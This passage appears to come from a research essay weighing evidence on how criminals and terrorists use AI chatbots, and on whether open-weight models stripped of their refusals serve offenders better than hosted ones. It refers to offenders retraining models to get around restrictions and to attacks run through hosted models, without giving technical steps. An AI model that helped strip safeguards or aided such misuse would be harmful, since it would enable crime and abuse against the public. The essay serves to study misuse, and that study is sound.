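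Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a much larger collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that offenders mostly adopted mainstream AI products instead of chatbots made for crime. AI had its main effects in fields that offenders had already automated, such as social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. Skilled programmers used AI for routine coding. Beginners got little from it compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating. This finding fits the part of prediction 4 about older tools that aren't AI models.

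Hughes and colleagues also think people have exaggerated the role of unrestricted chatbots in teaching hacking. New members of these forums value the company and belonging as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot supplies only the knowledge. Their evidence is limited because they studied small-scale offenders, not states or organised crime groups, and because people don't post about everything they do.

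Altered models may matter most for sexual imagery. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that communities of child abusers retrain AI models to suit their purposes and to get around restrictions. These offenders have a reason to make the effort, because mainstream companies try hard to block what they want and an image causes harm as soon as someone makes it, with no further skill or materials. But people can also produce abusive sexual images with a hosted tool. Early in 2026, people used Grok's image generator, which its owner had promoted as having few restrictions, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent.

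### What each kind of record misses

An AI company can observe only how its own customers use its models. TIME reports that in November 2025 Anthropic revealed it had intercepted a large cyber attack that used Claude Code. If the attackers also ran a model stripped of its refusals on their own machines, Anthropic's records could not have shown it. Cases compiled from company reports will therefore almost all involve hosted models.

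Such reports can also overstate a threat. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and that AI companies generally don't publish the data behind their claims. They cite an Anthropic report on espionage groups that used coding assistants to run ordinary hacking tools on a larger scale, and a reply suggesting that such attempts often failed.

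Police can get evidence that AI companies can't, because they can search the devices of people they arrest. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2025 that court filings and forensic reports increasingly include suspects' conversations with chatbots, according to DW. A stripped model takes up several gigabytes, so it would be hard to overlook on a seized laptop, though its owner may not have saved the conversations. Police evidence should therefore be less biased towards hosted models than company reports. But it covers only people who get caught, and security agencies often don't publish what they find.

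International reports mostly combine these sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents growing use of AI for scams, extortion and sexual imagery, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report also concludes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

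*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* links open-weight models to "many misuse incidents", particularly since such incidents have become much more common. Those incidents could still be a small share of the total, and an open-weight model used in a crime may not have had its refusals removed.

The AI tool behind a recorded incident is often unknown. TIME reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involved an unidentified AI developer. When a scam spreads on Facebook, journalists usually name Meta but not the software used to write the scam.

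A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of all attackers who consult AI use a stripped model at home. If their cases were as likely to become public as those involving hosted models, the chance that all five attackers with a named tool would have used a hosted one is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

Now suppose that a case involving a stripped model is only a fifth as likely to become public, or to be traced to the right tool. One in six recorded cases would then involve a stripped model, and the chance rises to

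(5/6)⁵ ≈ 40%.

Five cases therefore can't rule out widespread hidden use. Thirty could come close, because (5/6)³⁰ is about 0.4%. If Tech Against Terrorism published the tool used in each case in its tracker and none was a stripped model, it would be hard to argue that half of attackers use one, even with that much under-recording. The calculation assumes the cases are independent, which they may not be if journalists look for ChatGPT because they have heard of it.

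The records are even less suited to testing prediction 5, that refusals deter a minority. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a bombing and gives up after a refusal will never appear in a list of attacks. Hughes and colleagues found signs that safeguards limit criminal use, but they could not count the people who gave up. The companies might be able to count them, since their logs record what users did after a refusal until those users left.

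### Do stripped models suit offenders?

Tech Against Terrorism considers stripped models a major threat to national security because terrorists can run them offline, where nobody can monitor or stop them. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that the danger from generative AI in general is often overstated. They think it makes some tasks more efficient without giving terrorists much new capability.

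Both sides can appeal to the same list of qualities that terrorists want in a technology. Glazzard and colleagues cite the list, which includes being cheap, easy to get, simple to use, reliable and easy to conceal. The Provisional IRA, for instance, used a cheap timer that a Swiss company made to remind motorists about parking meters. A small stripped model has most of these qualities, since it costs nothing, works without an account and can't be withdrawn.

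ChatGPT has most of them too, and it is easier to set up and usually more capable, but the company may be watching. The argument for stripped models therefore depends largely on how much offenders care about privacy, and so far many seem not to have cared enough. Several people in the table revealed their plans, or at least their interests, to a company that could keep a record. Boko Haram's users worried about particular accounts becoming risky, but they responded by opening others.

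That could change if companies begin reporting more users to the police and newspapers keep printing suspects' chat logs, because careful offenders will then have a stronger reason to move to a local model. British Columbia has said it will sue OpenAI for failing to report the school shooter's violent conversations. Better refusals on hosted models could also push careful offenders toward local ones. Either change would probably still catch impulsive and careless offenders, who account for a good part of the cases in the table.

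The Nigerian interviews are evidence against the sceptics' view that jihadist groups would be slow to adopt AI. Glazzard and colleagues, writing two months before Juelich published, suggested that these groups might hesitate because their supporters would not accept an algorithm as a religious authority. That may well be true of sermons, but Boko Haram used AI for military questions, and one former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." The interviews also support the sceptics' other point, that existing tools often meet an offender's needs.

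The sceptics' case is strongest for weapons that require scarce skills and materials. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but, according to Glazzard and colleagues, has yet to show a serious operational capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise describes the likely effect of AI as "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A cumulative effect can still be large, and Broekaert and Clarke note that easier planning especially helps scattered groups and the lone attackers they inspire.

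Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information, but he told DW that he worries more about a chatbot acting as a bomb-making coach, which could help people who lack time or ability get much further. Such coaching would undermine prediction 6, because the model would then supply the competence. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks to involve AI in some way but doubts that it will make them more successful.

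The cases so far are closer to what Dass expects. None of the individuals in the table is known to have carried out an attack that would previously have taken an expert. The recorded attacks also do not seem to follow the supply of stripped models. The rise that Broekaert and Webber described took place in 2025, but the output of newly stripped models did not jump until November of that year, and the attackers whose tools are known were using ChatGPT.

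Ordinary crime may be growing faster. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses the OECD's incident records up to August 2026, finds that criminal misuse is rising rapidly, with strong evidence of fraud and cyber attacks. Its evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement. The rise in criminal misuse is compatible with prediction 6, but hosted models spread over the same period as stripped ones, so the trend can't show which contributed.

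### Evidence that would settle the question

A breakdown of Tech Against Terrorism's tracker by tool and date would be a good start. Police could also record whether or not each suspect's devices held a local model, because positive findings alone would be little help in estimating how common local models are. If stripped models suit offenders as well as Tech Against Terrorism fears, they should turn up more often among new suspects after companies that host models tighten their refusals or begin reporting more users. If suspects keep using mainstream chatbots, or abandon AI for older methods, that would support the sceptics.

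Finding a stripped model on a suspect's laptop would not prove that the model had helped. Investigators would also need to establish what the suspect asked, whether an ordinary model would have answered, and whether the answers helped the suspect do something they could not otherwise have done. A person who strips a model, gets a wrong answer and fails has misused the model without getting much uplift from it.

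Interviews like Juelich's could show how individual attackers came to use their tools, which is the largest gap in the table. Nobody has reported this for most of them, perhaps because ChatGPT is so well known that the question seems pointless. Where there is evidence of how people learned, it usually involves other people. Some learned from the trainers in Nigeria or from experienced users on criminal forums. Two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats and is unrelated to the Chinese AI company, also found extremists on Telegram exchanging prompts and links to chatbot conversations. The extremists were also splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, DW reports.
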